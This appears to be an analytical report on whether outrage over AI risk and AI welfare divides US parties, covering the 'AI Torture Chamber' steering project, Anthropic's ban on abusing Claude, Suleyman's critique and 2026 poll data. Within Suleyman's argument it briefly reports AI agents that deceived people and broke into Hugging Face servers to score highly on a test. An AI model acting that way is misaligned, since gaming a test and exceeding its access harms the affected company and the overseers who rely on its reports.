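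That is weak evidence that the book caused the attack, since many other people have read it without attacking anyone. Lehane's underlying worry is still reasonable. Someone who sincerely believes a company is about to kill everyone could persuade themselves that violence is justified, and writers who predict extinction should make clear that it isn't. But he accuses a whole movement, most of which wants laws and treaties. His accusation also gives people who like AI a reason to be outraged at those who warn about it, so an argument about risk can make both sides angry even if only one was angry at first.

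Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, thinks the money going to the opposing camps has polarized the field. In her view, policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, and pay too little attention to civil rights. The camps don't yet match the political parties, however. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right recently endorsed the same declaration on AI policy as Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left.

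### Do these messages change what people believe?

Some critics of AI safety groups worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits.

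Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, which fits the Seismic Foundation's finding. The catastrophic headlines made them more concerned about catastrophic risks but not less concerned about immediate harms, so there is little sign that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. A video about extinction could make someone more anxious about AI in general, and safety groups and civil rights groups may have less reason to compete for attention than they think.

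This is good evidence that a message about AI danger can affect opinion, because random assignment means worried people could not have chosen the worrying headlines themselves. But it is weak evidence about outrage, because a headline can make a catastrophe seem more likely without blaming anyone. To test whether blame adds to the effect, researchers could show people two equally accurate accounts of Anthropic's incidents, one focused on the configuration mistake and the models' reasoning, and the other on a company that ran its models without their usual safeguards.

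An average increase in concern also can't show whether the parties are moving apart. To find out, researchers have to estimate the effect separately for each party, then test whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would produce. That takes a much bigger sample than measuring the average effect.

Reading a few headlines in a survey is also different from following months of news about AI. The effect might fade by the next morning, or grow as people hear the same warning from friends and politicians. Outside an experiment, people would also come across Sacks's reply to the warnings, and perhaps a few alarms that turned out to be exaggerated. The seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues is closer to ordinary life, but it changed people's whole feeds, so it can't isolate the effect of a steady supply of videos about AI.

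## Do claims about AI welfare provoke the same reaction?

Claims about AI welfare can make people angry for opposite reasons. Some are furious at cruelty toward something that might suffer, and others at people who worry about software while humans and animals are in need. Both reactions appeared in autumn 2026, along with a lot of mockery. There is no good evidence that the dispute has divided Democrats from Republicans, because the data that could show it are missing.

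### The "torture chamber"

At the end of September 2026, the AI Torture Chamber went viral on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) traces the project's method to a paper by Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg, who studied 25 language models that anyone can download and modify. They found a pattern of internal activity that responded to harm aimed at the model, but not to a user's suffering. When they artificially strengthened this pattern, the models expressed feelings of worthlessness and chose to delete files much more often, including the model's own files. Strengthening a pattern linked to fear did not lead to the same choices.

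The creator of the Torture Chamber turned the pain signal up much further. At four times the baseline strength, a small model wrote, "I feel like I'm drowning, and I can't catch my breath." Beyond about six to ten times the baseline, the models stopped writing sentences and repeated themselves.

*Someone ‘Torturing’ LLMs in a Robot Prison Has Triggered the Dumbest Debate* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an X user who called a model's testimony "absolutely horrendous" and asked people to "mass report" the project to GitHub. The post meets Brady and colleagues' definition of outrage because it both expresses distress and blames someone. Some critics sent death threats, according to the headline of *'AI Torture Chamber' triggers massive backlash for putting chatbots in simulated pain* (Ferreira, 2026). GitHub put a content warning on the project but said it had not removed anything.

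Koebler was scornful of the critics, calling the project a "glorified text adventure game" and describing people who take AI consciousness seriously as a subset of "Silicon Valley cultists". Hawking (2026) argues in *'Torturing' LLMs Is Not Real* that pain requires consciousness, which AI models lack, so the models were only recycling torture fiction from their training data. But the full headline adds that "torturing" them "Still Probably Makes You a Bad Person". Evidently, people can disapprove of cruelty to a chatbot without believing that it can feel pain.

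The experiments can't show whether the models felt anything. A model trained on human writing would probably describe agony convincingly when someone pushes it toward the language of pain, whether or not it is in pain. The models' choices are harder to dismiss as just wording, but the models could have learned those from human writing too, since it is full of people who would give up almost anything to make pain stop.

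The clearest example of the opposite anger is Belshaw's (2026) blog post *AIs are not conscious*. Attempts to ascribe consciousness to AI models infuriate him, particularly because the "untold riches" going into AI could relieve the suffering of people and animals who certainly feel it. This is a better argument against spending so much on AI than against considering its welfare, since companies would still spend most of that money if nobody had thought about model welfare. Someone could still worry that sympathy for chatbots will crowd out sympathy for people. Hoes and Gilardi found no such crowding out between concern about existential risks from AI and concern about immediate ones, and researchers could run the same kind of test for AI welfare.

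### What Anthropic banned

Anthropic announced its rule on the abuse of models on October 8, about a week after the uproar, and the rule took effect on November 12. It was a small part of Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which mostly clarified existing rules on subjects such as fake accounts, weapons and surveillance. The company did not mention the Torture Chamber, which had not used its models.

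The rule prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Anthropic's models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the company as saying the rule applies only when users "repeatedly act cruelly toward our models, with no discernible purpose". Someone who swears at Claude for breaking their code does not violate the rule, nor does a novelist who writes about a tormented robot or a researcher who tests how a model responds to threats.

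Claude enforces the new rule mainly by ending the conversation. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also lets the company warn users or suspend their access for violations in general. SmarterArticles points out that the new rule appears in the same list as bans on harassing people and promoting cruelty to animals, which gives it more moral weight than its narrow wording suggests.

Anthropic first let some of its models end abusive conversations in August 2025. It said it was "highly uncertain" about their moral status, but wanted easy ways to reduce the risk to their welfare in case they had any. In tests, Claude Opus 4 had shown apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could.

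This reasoning does not require that Claude is conscious, or even that it probably is. If a precaution has almost no downside, a small chance of preventing real suffering could justify it. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes the values the company wants it to have, similarly leaves open whether Claude is a moral patient but calls the question "live enough to warrant caution".

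Another argument for the ban does not assume that Claude has any moral status. *Anthropic's Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI* (Harkness, 2026) draws on the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who believed that people have moral duties only to human beings but should still not be cruel to animals. He thought needless cruelty dulls compassion and makes people treat one another worse. Whether cruelty to chatbots has the same effect is a question about human behavior, so psychologists could study it without first determining whether chatbots are conscious.

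### Suleyman's objections

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, attacked Anthropic's approach three weeks before the ban. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) states that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer". He mainly criticizes Anthropic's constitution, because the company uses it to train Claude.

He argues that this training is circular. Anthropic teaches Claude that its moral status is uncertain, Claude then expresses that uncertainty, and people take this as a sign that it might have an inner life. He also objects that Anthropic trains Claude to behave like a person with preferences and a sense of self, which makes it look like someone who deserves protection.

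The circularity argument is a good reason to distrust what Claude says about itself, but it does not show that Claude feels nothing. If Microsoft trained a model to deny being conscious, the model's denials would be just as uninformative.

Suleyman relies on biology to argue that AIs don't suffer. He thinks consciousness probably evolved to help living things survive, and points out that language models have no body to keep alive or in balance. He may be right, but he accepts that the science of consciousness is not settled, and describes consciousness as "very likely" biological. This is weaker than his opening statement that AIs are not conscious, and it leaves some room for the caution he criticizes.

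His most serious worry is that an AI that is more capable than humanity and believes it has rights may be impossible to control. He asks readers to imagine that the AI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face had also believed that humans were imprisoning them unfairly. The example shows how much damage such agents can do, but not that a belief in their own rights would make them more dangerous, because by his account they deceived people and broke into servers simply to get a high score on a test.

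If Suleyman is right about control, Anthropic's precautions have a serious downside, and a small chance that models suffer may not justify them. This objection applies much more strongly to the constitution than to the ban, because a rule against tormenting Claude for hours need not teach Claude anything about its rights. Letting Claude end conversations is closer to what worries Suleyman, since it gives the model a small amount of power over its users.

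Suleyman has continued the argument since the ban. According to the Chinese news site Sina's *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识* (2026), he wrote on X on November 1 that companies must immediately publish any evidence that an AI is conscious enough to deserve welfare. So he leaves room for evidence to change his mind about whether AIs suffer. TechSpot covered his later podcast interview on the subject in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, whose full headline adds that he thinks this is "a dangerous mistake".

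### From uncertainty to hurt feelings

Some reporters covered the ban carefully. CBS News began with a joke about Elvis Presley's "Don't be cruel", but then explained how narrow the rule was. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026), a story by the news agency AFP, noted that the updated policy did not explicitly cite model welfare. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we don't know if the models are conscious".

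Headline writers elsewhere often replaced this uncertainty with feelings. TechSpot's headline described Anthropic as protecting "its AI's feelings", and the full headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* included the question "whose feelings are getting hurt here?" This is understandable, since "may or may not have morally relevant interests" would make a poor headline. But it makes a precaution sound like a belief that AI has feelings, and a reader who finds that belief ridiculous may never consider the argument for the precaution.

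The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* joked in its subheading that Anthropic was "outraged by the graphic horror of a chatbot typing 'Ow'". Anthropic's dry summary of its policy changes doesn't sound outraged. The joke is obviously an exaggeration, but people on social media already tend to overestimate how angry others are, and mockery like this could lead them to overestimate it more.

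Coverage of Suleyman's essay was also more combative than the essay itself. He called for an "urgent public debate" on how companies write their training documents. The full headline of TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* includes that phrase, but begins with the fight between the two companies. The headline is fair about his target, since he names Anthropic and criticizes it at length.

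AFP's story quoted Suleyman's essay, which it said he had written the previous month, and a sermon that Pope Leo XIV gave on the day of Anthropic's announcement. The quoted part of the sermon is about memory and the human soul, and doesn't mention Claude or how people should treat it. Even so, someone reading quickly could think that both men were responding to the ban.

These examples come from a few prominent stories and posts, so they can't show how common either kind of anger is or whether outraged posts about AI welfare spread further than calm ones. In these examples, people angry at cruelty called for punishment, while the opposing side mostly responded with ridicule. Belshaw's complaint about real people and animals is the only clear case of anger at neglect of the needy.

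### What the public believes about sentient AI

The dispute is a poor guide to public opinion, because most of the people arguing were already interested in AI. In the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys, a representative sample of American adults answers questions about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 3,500 responses collected in 2021 and 2023.

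In 2023, one in five adults believed that some existing AI systems were already sentient. 38% supported giving sentient AI legal rights, while 69% supported banning its development. Both moral concern for AI and opposition to building sentient AI had risen since 2021.

If the two figures cover the same respondents, at least 7% of adults must have supported both rights and a ban, because the figures add up to 107%. Someone can reasonably think both that companies should not create a being that suffers and that the law should protect it if they do. Suleyman also opposes building conscious AI, mainly because he fears losing control of it. People who worry about AI suffering and people who worry about AI taking over could therefore support the same ban for different reasons.

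The questions about rights are also about AI that is sentient by definition. Someone who thinks Claude is not conscious can support rights for sentient AI and still find Anthropic's policy absurd, so the 38% figure does not measure support for the ban on abuse. The surveys do not measure outrage either, and the 2023 results are too old to show how people reacted to the Torture Chamber.

### No party data, no party divide

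These AIMS figures are for the whole country, so they can't show party sorting. A party breakdown would also need a fairly large sample. With 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, each split about evenly on a question, the gap between the parties would have to be about 7 points to stand out from chance. Even then, a single survey couldn't show whether the gap was growing. Polls on AI risk in general can't replace questions about AI welfare, because someone who fears AI may want to protect it, ban it or shut it down.

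State laws on AI personhood are hard to interpret, though they seem to be a more direct test. Legal personhood lets something own property or go to court in its own name, and companies have it without being conscious. Idaho passed a law denying personhood to AI in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. In 2025, a Republican legislator in Ohio introduced a bill that would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent people from marrying them.

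Republicans held large majorities in the Idaho and Utah legislatures, so both bills could have passed without Democratic votes. Comparing how Democrats and Republicans in the same chamber voted would be a better test. Without vote counts by party, the laws are evidence of Republican interest in the subject but not of a party divide.

Even a party-line vote in Idaho or Utah would be ambiguous, because both laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment. A Democrat might have voted no to keep legal rights for rivers possible, without caring about chatbots. Idaho also passed its law months before the release of ChatGPT. A vote on a bill that dealt only with AI would be more informative, though some legislators might support it to stop companies from blaming their software for harm, rather than because they think AI can't suffer.

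The autumn dispute doesn't provide the missing evidence. Its best-known participants were two AI companies, technology journalists and people on X, and none of the arguments depends on party loyalty. Democrats could take up the complaint that rich companies care more about chatbots than workers, and Republicans could take up the religious objection that only humans have souls. Either party could also adopt the case against cruelty. If one party's leaders adopted it and the other's ridiculed them for it, each party's supporters might follow their leaders, but this is speculation so far.

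## Do surveys show views of AI risk dividing by party?

Democrats now worry more than Republicans about how fast AI is developing and how serious its risks are. In two polls from September 2026, the parties were more than 20 points apart. They still largely agree that AI should stay under human control, and majorities of both want more regulation. The few questions that pollsters repeated during 2026 show no clear trend, so it is hard to tell whether the gap is still growing.

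### Republicans used to worry more

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. At first, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%, as Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

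The gap closed because Republicans became less concerned and Democrats became more concerned, so the national average barely changed. A one-point gap can mean that two groups agree, or that their levels of concern are crossing as they move in opposite directions. If the parties were crossing in June 2025, Democrats should have been clearly more concerned than Republicans a year later.

Pew's 2026 figures don't settle whether views of AI risk divide by party. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, and that 40% expected it to have a negative effect on society, against 16% who expected a positive one. These are national totals for different questions. Democrats became more likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, but a change of president could explain that shift.

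*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) also found little difference between the parties. In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society, and 47.0% of Republicans and 48.7% of Democrats chose one of the two highest of five ratings. Answers differed much more by age, with 57% of people aged 18 to 25 choosing those ratings compared with 44% of people aged 65 and over. The researchers called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue".

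The parties were also close on the most extreme danger, at least in 2023. *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023), a short news item from the radio station WIOD, reports a YouGov poll in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

### The party gap, poll by poll

Several pollsters published party breakdowns in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a panel of Americans who answered some of the same questions in winter and summer. The online pollster YouGov asked in early May whether AI was moving too fast. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks later, and YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 adult citizens about it again in July. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a September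 poll on how serious people think the risks of AI are.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on another September poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Fox News (2026) asked voters in May about the purpose of AI policy. The latest party breakdown in the table comes from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

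In the last column, "D" means more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer, and "R" means more Republicans did. Words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own.

| Date | Pollster and sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pew, via Anderson and Bishop; US adults | "More concerned than excited" about growing use of AI in daily life | 46% | 59% | R +13 |
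| Aug 2023 | YouGov, via WIOD; registered voters | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% | R +3 |
| Jun 2025 | Pew, via Anderson and Bishop; 5,023 adults | "More concerned than excited" about growing use of AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | D +1 |
| Oct 2025 | Eom and colleagues; 2,519 adults | Top two of five answers to how risky AI will be for society | 49% | 47% | D +2 |
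| Feb–Mar 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center; 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | D +24 |
| 9–11 May 2026 | YouGov; US adults | AI development is moving "too fast" | 77% | 68% | D +9 |
| 15–18 May 2026 | Fox News; voters | Protecting the public interest should be the priority | 83% | 77% | D +6 |
| 29 May–1 Jun 2026 | YouGov; US adults | AI is advancing "too quickly" | 71% | 66% | D +5 |
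| Jun–Jul 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center; 1,320 adults | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | D +22 |
| 25–27 Jul 2026 | YouGov; 1,559 adult citizens | AI is advancing "too quickly" | 68% | 56% | D +12 |
| 18–21 Sep 2026 | YouGov; US adults | AI risks are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | D +24 |
| 24–28 Sep 2026 | AP-NORC, via Labow; 2,140 adults | AI in the US is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | D +22 |
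| Oct 2026 | Navigator Research; US public | Wants "more regulation" of AI | 74% | 61% | D +13 |
| Oct 2026 | Navigator Research; US public | More anxious than hopeful about AI | 46% | 34% | D +12 |

The polls define the groups in the two party columns slightly differently. Pew and Annenberg count independents who lean toward a party as its supporters, while YouGov reports independents separately. All of these polls predate the November midterms, so they can't show whether the end of the campaign pushed the parties further apart.

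### Shared goals, different alarm

Democrats and Republicans agree most about goals. In AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many wanted it to protect workers. Labow reported that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans held each view. The two groups also gave similar importance to promoting innovation.

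These goals are easy to endorse, though. People can call human control of AI extremely important whether they think it is already secure or expect to lose it next year. Their agreement on the goal is therefore weak evidence of how close they think the danger is, or what they would give up to avoid it.

Majorities of both parties support more regulation of AI. In Navigator Research's October poll, 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. Republicans (61%) were more likely than independents (56%) to want more. Even among people who love the technology, 57% wanted more regulation.

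But the parties can differ widely even when majorities of both agree. Democrats and Republicans were 22 points apart in the summer on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same gap that AP-NORC found on pace. Some of that gap may reflect opinions of the president, because a Republican who answers "too little" is criticizing a Republican administration, which is easier for a Democrat. Navigator Research asked about regulation itself instead of the government's record and found a smaller gap of 13 points. That fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two polls also used different samples.

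The parties differ more on how alarming AI is. The 24-point gap in YouGov's September poll is the largest on any question about risk in the table. It compares only the shares who called the risks "very serious", so it may overstate the disagreement. A Republican who considers the risks somewhat serious counts the same as one who thinks they are imaginary. The parties can look much closer when milder answers are included. In the Wisconsin survey, about 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society.

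Wording affects answers about extinction even more. At the end of May, YouGov asked people whether they agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that creating a superintelligent AI would kill all of humanity. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a Politico poll in September saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Many people evidently think AI could kill everyone but reject the claim that it certainly will. Alarm may also have grown between May and September, but the two questions are too different to measure that.

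Republicans and Democrats also have different priorities when safety might conflict with other goals. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that Republicans put more weight on economic growth and on competing with countries such as China, while Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm. In the May Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

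Even on China, however, whether views divide by party depends on the question. In March, Napolitan News (2026) asked which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow countries like China to take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk according to 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats. Republicans can be more eager than Democrats to beat China and still distrust companies that face few rules. Nearly a quarter of respondents were unsure.

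Annenberg's questions about specific effects of AI suggest that some of the party gap comes from older disagreements. In the summer, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, a gap of 21 points. On privacy, 74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans expected harm, a gap of 9 points. The parties disagreed about the environment long before AI chatbots, so a poll that asks about data centers and pollution may find a wider gap than one about privacy, even if Democrats and Republicans feel much the same about AI.

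### How large a gap could be chance?

Pollsters usually publish a margin of error for the whole sample. The margin for a party gap is much larger, because each party is only part of the sample and the figures for both parties can be wrong. For a 95% interval, it is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √[d × (p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who gave the answer, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of each in the sample. The design effect, d, accounts for weighting. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the population, which makes the results less precise, just as interviewing fewer people would.

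AP-NORC (2026) published a separate margin of error for each party in an April poll, so the design effect (d) can be calculated. The margin for the 882 Republicans was 4.3 points, compared with 3.3 for a simple random sample of that size. Squaring the ratio of the two margins gives a design effect of about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.8 for the poll's 1,198 Democrats, and Annenberg reports 1.67 for its summer survey.

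Suppose a pollster interviews 700 supporters of each party, about half of each party gives a certain answer, and the design effect is 1.8. The margin for the gap is then:

1.96 × √[1.8 × (0.25/700 + 0.25/700)] ≈ 0.07

The margin of error on the gap between the parties is plus or minus 7 percentage points. A gap of 9 points has an interval from 2 to 16, so it is weak evidence of a divide. The parties probably differ, but the difference could be trivial. A gap of 25 points has an interval from 18 to 32, which chance can't plausibly explain.

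The next table shows the formula's results for some of the real polls, assuming that Pew's sample had about 2,300 people from each party, that AP-NORC's September sample had the same party mix as its April one, and that every YouGov sample had about 480 Democrats and 510 Republicans, as July's did.

| Poll | Party gap | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pew on concern, June 2025 | D +1 | R +3 to D +5 |
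| YouGov on pace, early May 2026 | D +9 | D +2 to D +16 |
| YouGov on pace, late May 2026 | D +5 | R +3 to D +13 |
| Annenberg on regulation, summer 2026 | D +22 | D +15 to D +29 |
| YouGov on pace, July 2026 | D +12 | D +4 to D +20 |
| YouGov on seriousness, September 2026 | D +24 | D +16 to D +32 |
| AP-NORC on pace, September 2026 | D +22 | D +16 to D +28 |

The three largest gaps are far too big for sampling error to explain. The late May gap could easily be zero, and the July gap could be anything from slight to substantial.

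These intervals account only for chance variation in who is sampled. YouGov recruits volunteers to its panel and weights their answers to match the country, whereas AP-NORC and Pew select people at random. If Republicans who volunteer for online surveys like technology more than other Republicans do, a larger sample of volunteers would not correct the bias.

### Why the polls don't add up to a trend

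For questions about both pace and regulation, the largest change in the gap between the parties comes when the pollster changes. In date order, the gaps on pace are 9, 5, 12 and 22 points, which looks like a rapid split over the summer. The gaps on regulation are 24, 22 and 13 points, which could suggest that the parties are coming together.

The two pollsters' questions about pace evidently draw different answers. AP-NORC asked about AI development in the United States, and 8% of its respondents called it too slow, compared with no more than 2% in YouGov's polls. Some of the jump from 12 to 22 points may therefore come from the difference between the questions rather than from events between July and September. Some of it may also reflect a real change in opinion, since in September President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax.

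Even YouGov's own polls are not fully comparable with each other. The answers in early May add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents had no "not sure" option. About 12% of people chose none of the three answers about pace at the end of May, and about 11% in July. An unsure Republican who had to choose in early May might have answered "too fast", then been counted as undecided in later polls. This could explain some of the fall from 68% to 56% in the share of Republicans answering "too fast", although most of the fall came after the end of May, when the wording seems to have stayed the same.

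A change in a gap is also harder to detect than the gap itself, because it combines the errors of two polls. If each gap has a margin of error of 7 points, the change between them has a margin of about 10. The rise from 5 to 12 points between YouGov's later polls could easily be due to chance.

The Annenberg surveys are the best evidence about change within 2026, because 1,241 people took part in both. Between winter and summer, the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The 2-point drop in the gap between the parties is too small to mean anything.

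The same people changed their minds much more about data centers. Opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Both parties moved the same way and the gap between them narrowed slightly, from 18 points to 15, so alarm grew without sorting by party. However, people may oppose a data center because of noise or electricity bills, so their opposition is only an indirect sign of how they feel about AI risk.

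Pew's series is better for measuring change over several years. Republicans were 13 points more concerned than Democrats in 2023, and Democrats were 1 point more concerned in 2025. A 14-point shift in samples as large as Pew's is very unlikely to be chance. If Pew publishes a party breakdown of the same question from late 2026, it will show whether this shift continued. A new AP-NORC poll about pace would also help if it used the same wording as in September.

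### How AI compares with older disputes

AI still divides the parties much less than many other issues do. In the July YouGov poll, the same people answered questions about AI and several of those issues, which allows a fair comparison. The parties were 12 points apart on whether AI was advancing too quickly, 54 points apart on a large increase in defense spending (65% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats favored it), and 57 points apart on whether the country was spending too much on its war in Iran.

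A wide gap between the parties can open without decades of argument. In the same poll, 90% of Democrats but only 30% of Republicans disapproved of renaming the Department of Defense the Department of War. Few Americans are likely to have had an opinion on the renaming before the Trump administration raised it. The smaller gap on AI could therefore grow quickly too.

The parties look much further apart on AI when a question names politicians. In its winter survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). That 65-point gap is nearly three times the gap in the same survey on whether the government had regulated AI too little.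 The Harris question probably measured people's feelings about Trump and Harris more than their views of AI.

Still, the 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue in the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points for immigration, inflation and the economy. On AI regulation, 22% of each party's supporters thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump, while 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans thought this about immigration. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, concluded that the public was waiting to see what politicians would do.

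A 2025 poll on environmental harm found a similar pattern. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reported that Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry in the poll. The gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

Views of AI may divide more by how often people use it than by party. Navigator Research found that 58% of people who rarely or never used AI were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 26% of frequent users. That gap is 32 points, while the gap between the parties is 12. Women (45%) and men (34%) differed by about as much as the parties did.

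Young people have also become more negative about AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Among all adults, the share rose from 31% to 39%, close to its level in 2023. A party that campaigned against AI could therefore appeal to groups that do not vote as a bloc, such as young men and older women who avoid chatbots.

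### Which party do people trust on AI?

Polls from September 2026 disagree about which party people trust to deal with AI risk, which can't be inferred from a party gap in concern. In Axios, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a *New York Times*/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters.

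AP-NORC found almost a tie at the end of the month, with 23% of adults trusting the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Another 39% trusted neither, and nearly 20% trusted both equally. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), from the same week, Democrats led by 42% to 29% among registered voters. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters the same kind of question in April, Democrats led by 51% to 46%, which was within the margin of error.

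The polls disagree partly because they offered different answers. AP-NORC let respondents choose "neither", which was the most common answer. In Quinnipiac's poll, 13% said there was no difference between the parties, though that was not one of the options offered. In the Fox News poll, 97% of voters picked a party. When a poll makes it harder not to pick a party, more people probably pick the one they usually prefer.

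That could account for most of the Democrats' lead on AI in the Quinnipiac poll. They led by 13 points on AI and by 12 points on which party voters wanted to control the House of Representatives. Their 24-point lead on health care looks much more like a real reputation for handling the issue. AI also had the most people without a preference, with 29% seeing no difference between the parties or giving no opinion, compared with 10% on the economy and 9% on immigration.

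The *Times*/Siena result is harder to explain in this way. AI was the only issue on which Republicans did well in that poll, so some people who preferred Democrats on other issues must have preferred Republicans on this one. Perhaps some voters associated AI with economic growth or competition with China instead of with danger. The poll also came out before the others, in a month when politicians were talking a lot about AI, so opinion may have changed.

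The polls suggest that neither party has a secure advantage on AI. Ortutay and Sanders reported that only about half of the Democrats and half of the Republicans in AP-NORC's poll thought their own party would handle AI better, and about three in ten in each party trusted neither. That may change, because AI is becoming more important to voters. In Navigator Research's polling, the share of people who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. That was as many as chose crime or taxes, but far fewer than the 61% who chose inflation and the cost of living.

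### Outside the United States

There is less evidence from other countries, but ideology does not seem to shape views of AI regulation much. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. The public in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI. Support did not depend on whether people were on the political left or right, but it was higher among those who thought AI was risky.

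The researchers also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of invented policies. The policies varied in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. Again, left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ in their preferences.

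This result counts against the idea that caution about AI is naturally a left-wing position, but it is weaker evidence about American parties. The researchers measured ideology instead of party, and they combined all seven countries when they compared left and right, so a division in one country could fail to show up in the combined result.

A national average can also hide a division between parties. The 2,012 Americans in the study showed no clear preference between national and international rules, but the Fox News poll from May suggests this may reflect party division rather than indifference. American voters split 51% to 49% on coordinating with other countries, with most Democrats on one side and most Republicans on the other.

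## Is outrage causing the party gap, or are party leaders and interests?

Party leaders and older political disagreements explain the party gap over AI better than outrage does, though most of the evidence is indirect. Some of the widest gaps are on questions that involve President Trump, trust in the government or a subject that already divided the parties, such as policing. Outrage may still contribute, but nobody has measured whether people who see more angry posts about AI move further from the other party.

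### What each explanation predicts

There are three main explanations for the party gap besides outrage. People may take their view of AI from the politicians they support. They may trust the government more when their own party runs it, so Republicans may have become less worried about AI after Trump took office, whatever he said about it. Or they may judge AI by values and interests they already had, such as a dislike of regulation, a fear of China or worry about their own job.

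| Explanation | Where the gap should be widest | When it should open | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | Among people who see the most angry content about AI | Gradually, as people see more of it | An equally wide gap among people who rarely see any |
| Party cues | On questions where leaders have taken opposite sides | Soon after the leaders speak | Supporters who know their leader's view and keep their own |
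| Who holds power | On trust in the government and its allies | When the presidency changes hands | No change under a new president |
| Prior values and interests | Where AI touches an older dispute | Before leaders say much about AI | Wide gaps on questions unrelated to any older dispute |

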